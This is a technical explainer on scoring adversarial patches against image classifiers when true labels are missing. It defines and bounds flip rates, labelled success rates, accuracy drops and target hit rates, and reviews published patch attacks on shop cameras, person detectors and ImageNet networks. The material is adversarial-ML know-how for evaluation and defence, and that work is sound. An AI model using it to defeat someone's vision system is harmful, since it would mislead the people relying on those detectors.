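# Measuring how well adversarial patches fool image classifiers without labelled data

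## Adversarial patches and what labels are needed for

An adversarial patch is a bounded block of pixels, optimised to change an image classifier's output when it replaces part of an image. A patch is plainly visible and can look like a gaudy sticker, whereas earlier attacks spread faint noise over the whole image. Researchers usually score a patch by comparing the classifier's outputs with true labels, which record what each image shows. Owners of deployed classifiers often have no such labels for the images they care about most. What they can measure without them depends on what the labels contribute to a score.

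### What a classifier returns

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind many patch experiments, has 1,000 of them. For a picture $x$ the classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit $z_c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer, or prediction. Its answer before anyone adds a patch is the clean prediction.

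A classifier with three classes might give logits of 5 for "banana", 3 for "notebook" and 1 for "toaster". The softmax converts these to probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If a patch raises the toaster logit to 4.5, the probabilities become 57.4%, 7.8% and 34.8%. The answer is still "banana", so a count of changed answers would not include this case, even though the patch has moved a third of the probability to "toaster". Logits contain slightly more information than probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three would leave the percentages unchanged. These percentages are also not necessarily the chances of being correct, since the formula does not guarantee that answers given at 97% are right 97 times in 100.

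### How a patch enters the picture

Applying a patch digitally is a matter of overwriting pixels:

$$x' = (1 - m) \cdot x + m \cdot p$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $p$ is the patch, and $m$ is a mask of the same size as the picture, with ones where the patch goes and zeros elsewhere. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the patch replaces the original content where the mask is one and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. (Symbols vary between papers. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, uses $p$ for the mask.) The patched pixels can change by any amount, but the number of them is limited. The patches are squares that cover about 2% of the image in *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), about 5% in *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) and 14% in *IAP* (2025).

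Trained patches of this kind go back to Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*. They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16, a standard network, reported "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker on the same table it reported "toaster" with 99%. Their patch is the one that does best on average:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,s}\left[\log P\big(t \mid A(p, x, l, s)\big)\right]$$

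The operator $A$ applies a transformation $s$, such as a rotation or a change of scale, to patch $p$ and places it on picture $x$ at position $l$. The target $t$ is the class the patch should make the classifier predict. Because the average is over pictures, positions and transformations, a patch that works only against one background scores badly.

That formula requires images, a classifier and a chosen class, but no true labels. Labels are used afterwards, to measure how well the patch works.

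Brown and colleagues' patch is targeted, meaning that it should make the classifier report a chosen class whatever the picture shows. An untargeted patch only has to steer the classifier away from one label, and papers disagree about which label that is. Sharma and colleagues define an untargeted attack as one that leads the model to any label other than the true one. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes suppressing the clean prediction, which is the classifier's answer without the patch. The two definitions agree whenever the clean prediction is correct.

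The success rate also depends on how strictly success is defined. Karmon and colleagues made patches for about a hundred combinations of image, target class and position, and allowed pixel values outside the normal range. The network predicted the target class with at least 90% confidence in 79% of cases, and ranked it first at any confidence in 91%. In 98% of cases, the prediction differed from the original one. None of these counts uses a true label, because they all start from the classifier's own prediction on the clean image.

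Counting only how often a patch produces its target class can make a network seem nearly immune to patches that still lower its accuracy. Pintor and colleagues tested networks trained to resist adversarial changes. The patches almost never produced the target class on these networks, but they reduced accuracy about as much as they did on ordinary networks.

Patches also differ in how many images they have to work on. Brown and colleagues' patch is universal, meaning it is intended for many images. Karmon and colleagues first made patches for a single image and position, and shifting one of these by a pixel restored the classifier's original answer. They then trained universal patches on 100 images and tested them on 100 others. With pixel values kept in the normal range, the classifier ranked the target class first in 74.1% of attempts. A fair test of a universal patch needs held-out images,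 which are images that played no part in making or selecting the patch.

A success rate therefore means different things for universal patches and for patches made separately for each image. For a universal patch, it describes one object that somebody could print. *InfraPatch* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes a new patch for every image, so its rates of 86% to 100% on infrared-style pictures describe the procedure rather than any single patch.

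### What evaluators use true labels for

Evaluators first use labels to discard images that the classifier already gets wrong without a patch. If it calls a husky a wolf both with and without the patch, the patch did not cause the error. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar image recognition, accordingly counts an attack as successful only if the model was right without it and wrong with it. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) includes the same condition in its definition of a patch. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) uses labels only for this filter, then compares the patched prediction with the clean prediction for each remaining image.

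Labels are also needed to exclude pictures that already belong to the target class. A toaster patch on a photograph of a toaster will count as a success even if the patch does nothing. Hu and colleagues keep an image for classification only if the clean answer is correct and is not the target. Pintor and colleagues left out target-class pictures when they made their patches, but their formula for the success rate averages over the whole test set. This hardly matters on ImageNet, where 1,000 equally common classes limit the error to at most a tenth of a percentage point. With 30 equally common classes, the error could reach 3.3 points, and if a camera points at target-class objects all day, it could account for most of the measured success rate.

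Without labels, images of the target class can be partly filtered out by dropping every image that the classifier assigns to that class before the patch is added. If the target is "toaster", this still leaves the toasters that the classifier failed to recognise. When the patch changes one of those predictions to "toaster", the score counts a successful attack even though the new prediction is correct.

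Finally, a label settles what an error is. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in use by what they compare the new answer with:

- Prediction change: the answer differs from the classifier's answer on the original picture.
- Corrupted instance: the answer differs from the true class of the original picture.
- Error region: the answer differs from the true class of the altered picture.

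Only the prediction-change definition does not require true labels. It agrees with the error-region definition if the classifier was right about the original image and the alteration does not change the true class.

Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error region, and they use a toy problem to show how much the definitions can differ. A rule must recognise random bit strings that have a 1 in all of certain positions. Suppose the true rule names 4 positions and the learned rule names 40. By their theorems, changing the learned rule's answer takes about 20 altered bits on average, while reaching a string that the rule gets wrong takes at most 5. Measuring by prediction change would therefore make the rule look at least four times as robust as it is. Because the problem uses bit strings rather than photographs, the result gives no estimate of the gap for patches, but it shows that the definitions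 are not interchangeable.

Assuming that the true class is unchanged is less safe for patches than for faint noise, because a patch can cover the object. If a sticker hides the banana, "banana" may no longer be the right label. Karmon and colleagues put their patches near the corners, where they were least likely to cover the main object, while Brown and colleagues used random positions. ImageNet also has only one label per picture, though a scene may contain several things. Karmon and colleagues observed that many universal patches resemble their target class to some extent, so it is unclear whether "toaster" is wrong for a table with something toaster-like on it. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that labels for altered inputs usually do not exist, which makes the error region impossible to measure in most cases, and uses the original input's label instead.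 Even a fully labelled test set therefore relies on a convention about what the patched picture shows.

### Plenty of pictures, few labels

Shops without staff rely on cameras to track what customers pick up. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) examines patch attacks on these shops' object detectors, which draw a box around each item and name it. Its main scores, average precision and recall, both need boxes that a person has drawn and labelled.

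A shop that uses a classifier on cropped pictures of its goods has the same labelling problem. One camera saving one frame a second produces 86,400 frames a day. At an assumed five seconds per label, labelling a day's footage takes 120 hours. According to *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (2023), it is common after deployment for unlabelled data to far outnumber labelled data, and for the new pictures to be noisier than the original set and come from a different distribution. Old labelled test pictures are therefore a poor substitute for the footage.

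One response is to estimate accuracy without labels. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) treats this as a prediction problem, where a second function takes the classifier and an unlabelled set and estimates the accuracy. A simpler method, which *K-means Clustering Based Feature Consistency Alignment for Label-free Model Evaluation* (2023) summarises, fits a threshold on the classifier's confidence and takes the share of pictures above it as the accuracy. This method is poorly suited to patches. The sticker on Brown and colleagues' table produced a wrong answer at 99% confidence, which the method would very likely count as correct.

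More directly, the shop can paste the patch into its own frames and compare the classifier's predictions before and after. The flip rate is the share of frames whose predicted class changes. Computing it requires two runs of the classifier per frame and no human judgement.

### No labels, no internals, no data

"Label-free", "black-box" and "data-free" sound alike, and papers combine them freely, but they name different shortages.

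| What is missing | What one can still compute | What is out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | Flip rate; target hit rate (the share of patched images assigned to the target class); changes in probabilities and logits; gradients, if the model is open | Accuracy; labelled success rate (the share of correctly classified images that the patch turns into errors) |
| Access to model internals | Any score built from the outputs that the system returns; with labels, accuracy and labelled success rate too | Gradients, internal activations and whatever depends on them |
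| Images of any kind | The classifier's response to the patch alone, or on blank or generated backgrounds | Any rate for the pictures the system actually meets |

A company that runs its own classifier on unlabelled footage lacks only labels. It can still compute gradients and use them to make many kinds of saliency map, which score each image region by its influence on the output. By contrast, someone testing an online service with a labelled photo collection can measure the labelled success rate but has no access to the network's internals.

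Security researchers call access to a network's parameters and gradients white-box access, and the lack of it black-box access. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency, treats attacks under the two conditions separately. If a black-box service returns only its top class, an evaluator can measure the flip rate and the target hit rate. If it returns probabilities for all classes, the evaluator can also measure probability shifts too small to change the top class, and recover the differences between logits. Scores that need only predicted classes, probabilities or logits are outputs-only measures, and they suit an evaluator who has neither labels nor access to the network's internals. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) defines a patch attack on a black-box classifier as one that makes the output on the patched image differ from the output on the clean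 image.

"Data-free" is the most misleading of the names because it usually describes only how the perturbation was made, not how it was scored. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) uses no training images to make its whole-image noise, but it measures the share of changed predictions on 50,000 validation images. The averages are 69.24% with white-box access and 45.13% without. *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) also needs test images to measure its fooling rate, which is the same share. Sharma and colleagues describe a patch counterpart made with no knowledge of the training data.

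An evaluator who has no images has to generate some. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) uses samples from a generative model, a network that produces artificial images, to audit online face recognition services from outside. Its score concerns small perturbations spread over the image, so it does not apply directly to patches. Generated images could still replace real ones in a patch test, but a flip rate measured on generated shop shelves holds for the real shop only to the extent that the generated shelves resemble the shop's own.

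## Success rates with and without true labels

A shop owner who has measured a flip rate probably wants to know how many correct answers the patch would make wrong. The flip rate puts limits on that number, and how close together they are depends mostly on the classifier's accuracy without the patch.

### Four scores from two runs of the classifier

Let $f(x)$ be the class that the classifier predicts for picture $x$, $x'$ the same picture with the patch, $y$ the true class and $t$ the target class. $\Pr[\ldots]$ stands for the share of test images that meet a condition, and a vertical bar restricts the count to images that meet the condition after it. The clean accuracy, or share of images classified correctly without the patch, is $a = \Pr[f(x) = y]$. The four scores are:

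$$\text{Flip rate:} \quad F = \Pr[f(x') \neq f(x)]$$

$$\text{Labelled success rate:} \quad s = \Pr[f(x') \neq y \mid f(x) = y]$$

$$\text{Accuracy drop:} \quad D = \Pr[f(x) = y] - \Pr[f(x') = y]$$

$$\text{Target hit rate:} \quad H = \Pr[f(x') = t]$$

Only the labelled success rate and the accuracy drop contain $y$.

Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 images right, so $a = 0.80$. The patch turns 460 of those 800 answers wrong. Of the 200 answers that were already wrong, 60 stay the same, 120 change to a different wrong class, and 20 become right by luck. This means 600 predictions have changed, so the flip rate is 0.60. The labelled success rate is 460/800, or 0.575. The classifier now gets 360 images right, so the accuracy drop is 0.80 − 0.36 = 0.44. If 300 of the patched images are classified as the target class, the target hit rate is 0.30.

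The flip rate predates the adversarial patch. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single pattern of faint noise that would change a network's answer on most photographs. The noise covered the whole picture and, in one version, changed no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of about 250. They measured the proportion of images whose predicted label changed, which they called the fooling ratio or fooling rate. Noise made using 10,000 training images had fooling rates between 77.8% and 93.7% on 50,000 held-out images, depending on the network. These rates were at most 1.9 percentage points below those on the images used to make the noise.

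They often call these images "misclassified", but the formula also counts images that move from a wrong class to the right one. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes the measure as the most widely adopted metric for universal noise, and *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) still calls it the most common one. It applies to patches without modification, because the formula does not depend on how $x$ became $x'$.

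### What papers mean by "attack success rate"

Patch papers more often report an "attack success rate", a name that covers at least six different quantities. In *MVPatch*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) use it for a flip rate, the share of test pictures on which an object detector's output differs from its output on the clean picture. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026), it is the labelled success rate. The "flip ASR" in *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions from text and images, needs labels despite its name, because it counts incorrect decisions among samples that the model first got right. The older name, "fooling rate", is also ambiguous. *SAIPAS* credits its "fooling rate" to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, although it is a labelled success rate.

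*The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), on traffic-sign recognition, counts images that the model classifies correctly before the attack is triggered and wrongly afterwards, but divides by all images instead of only those classified correctly at first. The result is $a \cdot s$, the clean accuracy times the success rate on correctly classified images, so it can never exceed the clean accuracy. For example, if a classifier is 80% accurate, an attack that makes every correct answer wrong scores 80%.

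*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) counts an attack as successful whenever the classifier's output differs from the true label, even if the classifier was already wrong before the attack. By this definition, a patch that has no effect scores 20% against the same classifier.

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, define their success rate in much the same way, as the share of pictures of people in which the network misses the person. But their published percentages fit a different formula, the accuracy drop divided by the clean accuracy. For one network they report an accuracy of 99.40% without the patch, 33.40% with it, and a success rate of 66.40%. Their other three networks fit this formula to within about a hundredth of a percentage point. If the accuracies refer to pictures of people, the stated definition would give 66.60% for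 the first network. The difference is trivial for a network that starts at 99%, but in the 1,000-image example the accuracy-drop formula gives 0.55 and the stated definition gives 0.64.

For targeted patches, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, report the fraction of patched images that the network assigns to the target class, which is the target hit rate. Applied to the single imagined experiment above, these definitions produce six different success rates:

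| Quantity | Formula | Value in the example | Where it appears as a success or fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share wrong with the patch | $1 - (a - D)$ | 0.64 | *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*; the definition in Cools and colleagues |
| Flip rate | $F$ | 0.60 | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues |
| Labelled success rate | $s$ | 0.575 | *SAIPAS*; *The Role of Input Dimensionality*; *DecisionRobust* |
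| Relative accuracy drop | $D/a$ | 0.55 | the percentages in Cools and colleagues |
| Right before, wrong after, out of all images | $a \cdot s$ | 0.46 | *The Fluorescent Veil* |
| Target hit rate | $H$ | 0.30 | Kazoom and colleagues |

Papers also differ in which images they count and how they treat repeated attempts. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) keeps only images on which a plain grey patch does no harm. *DecisionRobust* reports each rate both per attempt and per sample, counting a sample as a success if any attempt on it works. The per-sample rate grows with the number of attempts. If five independent attempts each have a 30% chance of success, at least one works on 83% of samples. Readers therefore need to compare two papers' formulas before comparing their success rates.

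### How far a flip rate pins down the labelled success rate

The patch can change a prediction that was right or one that was wrong. Let $w$ be the flip rate on the images that the classifier already gets wrong:

$$w = \Pr[f(x') \neq f(x) \mid f(x) \neq y]$$

On correctly classified images, a changed answer is always a wrong answer, so the flip rate there is simply $s$. Correct images make up a share $a$ of the total and the others a share $1 - a$, which gives:

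$$F = a \cdot s + (1 - a) \cdot w$$

Without labels nobody can observe $w$, but it has to lie between 0 and 1. Solving for $s$ and putting in the two extremes gives the limits:

$$\frac{F - (1 - a)}{a} \;\leq\; s \;\leq\; \frac{F}{a}$$

A negative lower limit becomes 0, and an upper limit above 1 becomes 1. For $a = 0.80$ and $F = 0.60$, the labelled success rate lies between 0.40/0.80 = 0.50 and 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. It is 0.50 if the patch flipped all the answers that were already wrong, and 0.75 if it flipped none of them.

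When both limits lie between 0 and 1, the gap between them is $(1-a)/a$. That is 5 percentage points for a classifier with 95% accuracy, 25 points at 80%, and 100 points at 50%, where a flip rate of 0.5 is compatible with any labelled success rate. Flip rates near 0 or 1 are more informative than those in the middle. With $a = 0.80$, a flip rate of 0.95 means that the patch turns at least 94% of correct answers into wrong ones, and a flip rate of 0.05 means that it does so for at most 6%.

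Assuming that $w$ is at least as large as $s$ narrows the range further. The assumption is plausible because the top class in a wrong prediction often scores only slightly above the next, and a patch should change such predictions more easily than confident ones. $F$ is a weighted average of $w$ and $s$, so under this assumption it cannot be smaller than $s$, and the range in the example shrinks to between 0.50 and 0.60. An evaluator can check the assumption on an old labelled test set but cannot confirm that it holds for the new, unlabelled images.

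The limits require the clean accuracy $a$ on the images under test. If those images have no labels, $a$ must also be assumed, usually from results on an older test set. That figure is likely to be too high, because new footage tends to be harder to classify. A lower $a$ reduces the lower limit and raises the upper one, so the cautious choice is the lowest accuracy that seems plausible. If the classifier in the example might be only 70% accurate on the new images, the labelled success rate could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.86.

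If somebody can label even a few of the new images, that is a better use of effort than estimating $a$. Labelling 200 images drawn at random takes about 17 minutes at five seconds each. The classifier will get around 160 of them right, and the labelled success rate measured on those 160 has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way. The full width of that interval is still less than the 25-point range that the flip rate gives even when $a$ is known exactly. The limits are worth using when nobody can supply labels, or for checking a published rate against the other numbers reported with it.

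### Why accuracy falls by less than the flip rate

The accuracy drop is the score that most people would reach for first, and it always understates how much a patch disturbs the classifier, or at best equals it. Let $r$ be the share of initially wrong answers that the patch happens to correct. Accuracy loses the correct answers that turn wrong and gains the lucky corrections:

$$D = a \cdot s - (1 - a) \cdot r$$

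Subtracting this from the flip rate leaves:

$$F - D = (1 - a)(w + r)$$

Neither factor can be negative, so the accuracy drop can never exceed the flip rate. In the example, $w$ is 140/200 and $r$ is 20/200, so the difference is $0.20 \times 0.80 = 0.16$, which matches the flip rate of 0.60 minus the accuracy drop of 0.44. Part of this difference comes from the 120 images that move from one wrong class to another, which count as flips but don't change the accuracy. The other 20 images move from a wrong class to the right one. They count twice, because each adds a flip and also offsets a correct answer lost on another image.

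With two classes, the flip rate and the accuracy drop can differ widely, because a wrong answer that flips can only become the right one. If a two-class system is right half the time and a patch reverses every answer, the flip rate is 100% and the accuracy drop is zero.

Patches probably don't often correct wrong predictions by chance when there are many classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that their untargeted noise pushed most images into a handful of dominant labels. Such a change can correct a prediction only if the image's true class is one of those labels. Likewise, if a universal patch changes nearly every prediction to "toaster", those changes can correct only images of toasters.

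If an attack cannot correct a wrong prediction, the labelled success rate equals the relative accuracy drop, $D/a$. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* uses this relation, written as accuracy under attack $= a(1 - s)$, which is exact there because the attack touches only images that the network classifies correctly. A patch pasted onto every image may correct some wrong predictions, so the labelled success rate is at least $D/a$. Any pair of published accuracies, with and without the patch, therefore gives a lower bound of $D/a$ on the labelled success rate and of $D$ on the flip rate.

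### Target hits when some images show the target

Images that actually show the target class can inflate a hit rate. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) removes these images before computing its targeted fooling rate, a step that requires labels. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* defines the targeted rate over all images, including those that show the target class.

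How much this matters depends on their share, $q$. Let $h$ be the hit rate on images that do not show the target, which is the number an evaluator wants, and $g$ the hit rate on images that do:

$$H = (1 - q) \cdot h + q \cdot g$$

Again $g$ is unknown but lies between 0 and 1, and so:

$$\frac{H - q}{1 - q} \;\leq\; h \;\leq\; \frac{H}{1 - q}$$

If the measured hit rate is 0.40 and one image in a thousand shows the target, as on a balanced ImageNet test set, the true rate lies between 0.399 and 0.400 and the problem can be ignored. If one image in ten shows the target, the true rate lies between 0.333 and 0.444. The lower end is more realistic, because a patch made to produce "toaster" is unlikely to stop the classifier from recognising a real toaster unless the patch covers it. Like the clean accuracy, the share of images that show the target, $q$, has to come from outside knowledge, though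 a shop's sales records might give a fair idea of how often toasters pass the camera.

Dropping the images that the classifier already assigns to the target class narrows this range without any labels. Suppose that 10% of images show a toaster, and that the classifier recognises 80% of them and wrongly reports a toaster in 1% of the rest. After the filter, about 2.2% of the remaining images still show a toaster. A hit rate of 0.40 on the remaining images then means a true figure between 0.387 and 0.409, a range about a fifth as wide as before. The weak point is the assumed 80% recognition rate, because a classifier that does badly on toasters in the new footage leaves more of them in, and the evaluator cannot tell without labels.

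After this filter, every hit is also a flip, since the patched prediction is the target and the clean prediction was something else. The evaluator can split the flips into those that went to the target and those that went to other classes. Two patches with the same flip rate may differ in whether they steer the classifier to the target or only change its prediction.

### ImageNet-Patch and what its numbers imply

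ImageNet-Patch, the best-known public set of ready-made patches, shows how far these scores can diverge on real networks. Pintor and colleagues released it in 2022. It contains ten patches, each 50 pixels square and aimed at a different class, such as "banana", "plate" or "electric guitar". They used 20 images to make each patch, and designed it to work on all three of the older networks AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet. They then applied each patch, with random shifts and rotations, to 5,000 other ImageNet pictures, producing 50,000 patched images for testing classifiers.

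Pintor and colleagues report three metrics. Clean accuracy and robust accuracy are the shares of correct answers without and with the patch. Their "success rate" is the target hit rate, taken over all images. They did not report flip rates or labelled success rates, but the two accuracies supply a floor for each. The table gives their figures for seven of the 15 networks that they examined in detail, with the two floors worked out from them, all in per cent:

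| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch | Accuracy drop (floor for flip rate) | Floor for labelled success rate | Target hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (used to make the patches) | 56.2 | 11.3 | 44.9 | 79.9 | 25.6 |
| ResNet18 (used to make the patches) | 69.7 | 28.9 | 40.8 | 58.5 | 43.1 |
| SqueezeNet (used to make the patches) | 58.0 | 9.4 | 48.6 | 83.8 | 61.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7 | 46.9 | 22.8 | 32.7 | 9.0 |
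| MobileNet | 73.7 | 54.1 | 19.6 | 26.6 | 1.7 |
| A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes | 64.1 | 48.6 | 15.5 | 24.2 | 0.3 |
| A network trained on far more images | 83.8 | 77.4 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 0.8 |

On MobileNet, the patches produced their target class on 1.7% of images, but they caused the model to misclassify at least a quarter of the images it had classified correctly without them. Treating the 1.7% "success rate" as a labelled success rate would understate the labelled rate by a factor of 15 or more.

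SqueezeNet shows the opposite effect. Its hit rate of 61.0% is higher than its clean accuracy of 58.0%, so at least 3 of every 100 images were misclassified without the patch and classified as the target with it. Unless SqueezeNet already classified many clean images as the target, nearly all of its hits are also flips. Its flip rate must then be around 61% or more, about 12 points above what the accuracy drop alone would suggest.

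Pintor and colleagues also counted how often the target class was among the classifier's top five or top ten answers. On GoogLeNet, the target ranked first 9.0% of the time, in the top five 32.6% of the time, and in the top ten 48.2% of the time. On many images, the patch moved the target far up the ranking without making it the top answer.

The researchers extended the test to 127 networks and found the same pattern. With randomly generated patches, a network's accuracy with the patch was close to a linear function of its accuracy without one. The relation was looser with the optimised patches. Networks trained to resist adversarial noise kept more of their accuracy than expected from this linear relation, as did networks trained on much larger datasets, though to a smaller degree. Training on artificially varied images did not help in general. The researchers call the benchmark a fast first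 approximation because it reuses patches made for three particular networks, whereas an attacker would make a patch for the network under attack.

That limitation matters for the newer results. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested the same ten patches on ten classifiers, including two vision transformers, which split a picture into tiles and relate each tile to the others. The patches lowered the transformers' accuracy only slightly, from 85.10% to 82.68% for ViT-B/16 and from 85.74% to 83.71% for Swin-Tiny, with "attack success rates" of about 0.7% on both. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fell from 82.70% to 60.85%.

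Kumar and Agarwal give no formula for their success rate, but their reported accuracies rule out two definitions. The reported rate for ResNet-50 is 7.04%, while its accuracies imply a labelled success rate of at least 26%. A flip rate would also be higher than 7.04%, because accuracy dropped by almost 22 points and at least that share of predictions must have changed. The reported rate is consistent with a target hit rate, and for the three networks used to make the patches, the values are within about three points of those in ImageNet-Patch. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, which counts only images classified correctly without the patch, reports an attack success rate of 39% for one of the same patches, placed at random and tested on a ResNet-50. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but the difference in definition probably explains most of the gap between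 7% and 39%.

The low figures for transformers come from ten patches made for other networks, and patches made for the transformers themselves succeed far more often. Kazoom and colleagues adjusted their patches using the attacked network's outputs. On ViT-B/16, their 32 by 32 pixel patches reached a target hit rate of 98.38% at positions chosen from a saliency map but only 2.66% at random positions, so a hit rate is hard to interpret without the placement rule. They claim rates consistently above 99% in their abstract, but their own results contradict this: patches of the same size reached only 33.39% on the related ViT-B/32, even at the chosen positions. Cools and colleagues attacked four transformers with success rates between 40.04% and 99.97%, though their patches were much larger and the networks only had to distinguish people from everything else.

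Kumar and Agarwal also added image noise on top of the patches. The patch alone reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 29.78%, and adding Gaussian noise reduced it to 3.40%. They conclude that noise makes the patches more effective, but they give no accuracy for noise without a patch, and noise alone would have caused some of the extra loss. The target hit rate, which rose from 46.11% to 78.31%, is better evidence for their claim, because there is no obvious reason why noise alone would make the model choose the particular class that each patch was made for.

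## Control patches, new images and changed viewing conditions

Kumar and Agarwal did not test noise without a patch, and most flip rates lack a similar comparison. Suppose a shop owner sticks a patch on a shelf and 60% of the classifier's predictions change. The pattern on the patch may be the cause, but the patch also hides whatever is behind it, as a blank card of the same size would. If the frames with the patch were taken at a different hour or from a slightly different camera angle, some predictions would have changed even without the patch.

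Such natural changes can be large. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) grouped 57,897 video frames, none with a patch, into 3,139 sets that people had checked for visual similarity. When they scored each classifier on the worst frame in each set, median accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on one of their two collections and by 10 on the other.

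*Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (2019) measures the same instability by the share of correctly classified frames whose neighbouring frame is also classified correctly. Comparing average accuracy would not reveal the instability, because neighbouring frames are equally hard on average. Without labels, the owner can count how often the prediction changes between neighbouring clean frames. If it changes 8% of the time, a flip rate measured from before-and-after footage includes roughly 8 percentage points of ordinary flicker.

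Pasting the patch into existing frames removes this problem because nothing else in the picture changes, but the effect of covering pixels remains.

### Excess over a control patch

A control patch is a non-adversarial patch of the same size and position, such as a white square. If $x^c$ is picture $x$ with the control patch on it, the excess flip rate is:

$$E = \Pr[f(x') \neq f(x)] - \Pr[f(x^c) \neq f(x)]$$

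Both terms must use the same images and the same patch position on each image. Otherwise the control patch might cover bare shelf while the adversarial patch covers the goods, and the difference would partly measure placement. The calculation takes three classifier runs per image and no labels.

Suppose the adversarial patch changes the prediction on 300 of 500 frames and a white square changes it on 100. Both change it on 90 frames, only the adversarial patch does on 210, and only the white square does on 10. The adversarial patch's excess over the white square is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, or equivalently (210 − 10)/500.

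Subtracting the white square's rate of changed predictions from the adversarial patch's rate can understate the pattern's effect. If the white square changed half of all predictions, the difference could not exceed 0.50, even if the adversarial patch changed every prediction. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* avoids this by counting successes only on images where the model still finds the person under a grey square. With the white square as the control, the same rule keeps the 400 of the 500 frames where the square does not change the prediction. The adversarial patch changes the prediction on 210 of those 400, or 52.5%.

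This conditional rate has its own drawback, because each model is scored on a different set of images. InternVL3-2B, a model that takes both text and images, found the person under the grey square in only 305 of 999 street scenes, mainly because it missed most people even without a patch, so its score covers fewer than a third of the scenes. The excess flip rate uses every image, which makes it easier to compare between classifiers. An evaluator who has run the control can report both numbers without any further runs.

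Target hit rates depend less on a control for covering, because a white square will rarely make a classifier answer "toaster".

### Which control to use

Measuring a target hit rate requires a different control, such as a picture of the target object. Brown and colleagues used a picture of a real toaster, and tested each patch at each size on 400 random images. The toaster picture had a much lower hit rate than the optimised patches, which shows that the patches did not work simply by adding a toaster to the scene.

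A plain grey square may be too mild a control for flip rates. *OASIC* (2026), a study of classification when objects are partly hidden, found that textured coverings such as vegetation and rubble reduced performance more than uniform grey ones. An adversarial patch is usually heavily textured, so the extra flips it causes compared with a grey square may include some that any busy pattern would cause.

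The ranking of controls also varies with size and position. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden backdoors in AI models, compares optimised patches with black squares, random noise and a sign that the model had never learned. In the background, black squares and noise had no effect at any size, while the unfamiliar sign had some effect, but significantly less than the optimised patches. As the patches shrank, the sign and the noise almost always succeeded less than 10% of the time, while black squares still exceeded that rate in some attacks.

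Hu and colleagues used several controls, including unoptimised random grey patterns of equal area, which test the effect of the patch's content, and an optimised patch at a random position, which tests the effect of its placement. An evaluator who has tried several control patterns can subtract the highest of their flip rates from the optimised patch's flip rate, which gives the most cautious estimate of what the optimised pattern adds.

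Controls can change the interpretation of a published result. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) tests patches that hide people from object detectors. It uses each detector's own predictions on the clean images as the reference labels, so every detector starts with an average precision of 100. An older patch, trained on YOLOv2, lowered that detector's score to 24.97, while a random patch lowered it only to 92.23. On YOLOv5x, which was not used in training, the same patch lowered the score to 80.65 and the random patch lowered it to 88.40. A random patch therefore accounts for more than half of the apparent transfer to YOLOv5x.

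The same work includes a physical test with life-sized cardboard figures and a screen that displays each patch in the same place. A black screen and random noise serve as controls. Detection generally weakened as the camera moved away, even with no adversarial patch on display, so a control measured at two metres is not a valid comparison for a patch seen at nine.

### A white paper square in front of a vase

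In *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2020, first released in 2019), Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero tested how well printed patches hid a green vase from YOLOv2. They fixed the camera settings and mounted each patch on a Plexiglas sheet five inches from the camera. The vase stood 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 inches behind the sheet, with the patch in the centre or slightly to the right, under a halogen or an LED bulb. They recorded 500 frames in each of these 20 conditions. They tested three trained patches and a two-inch square cut from white office paper.

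Their score is the mean difference in detection frequency with and without the patch:

$$S(P, E) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \frac{f_{\emptyset,e} - f_{P,e}}{n}$$

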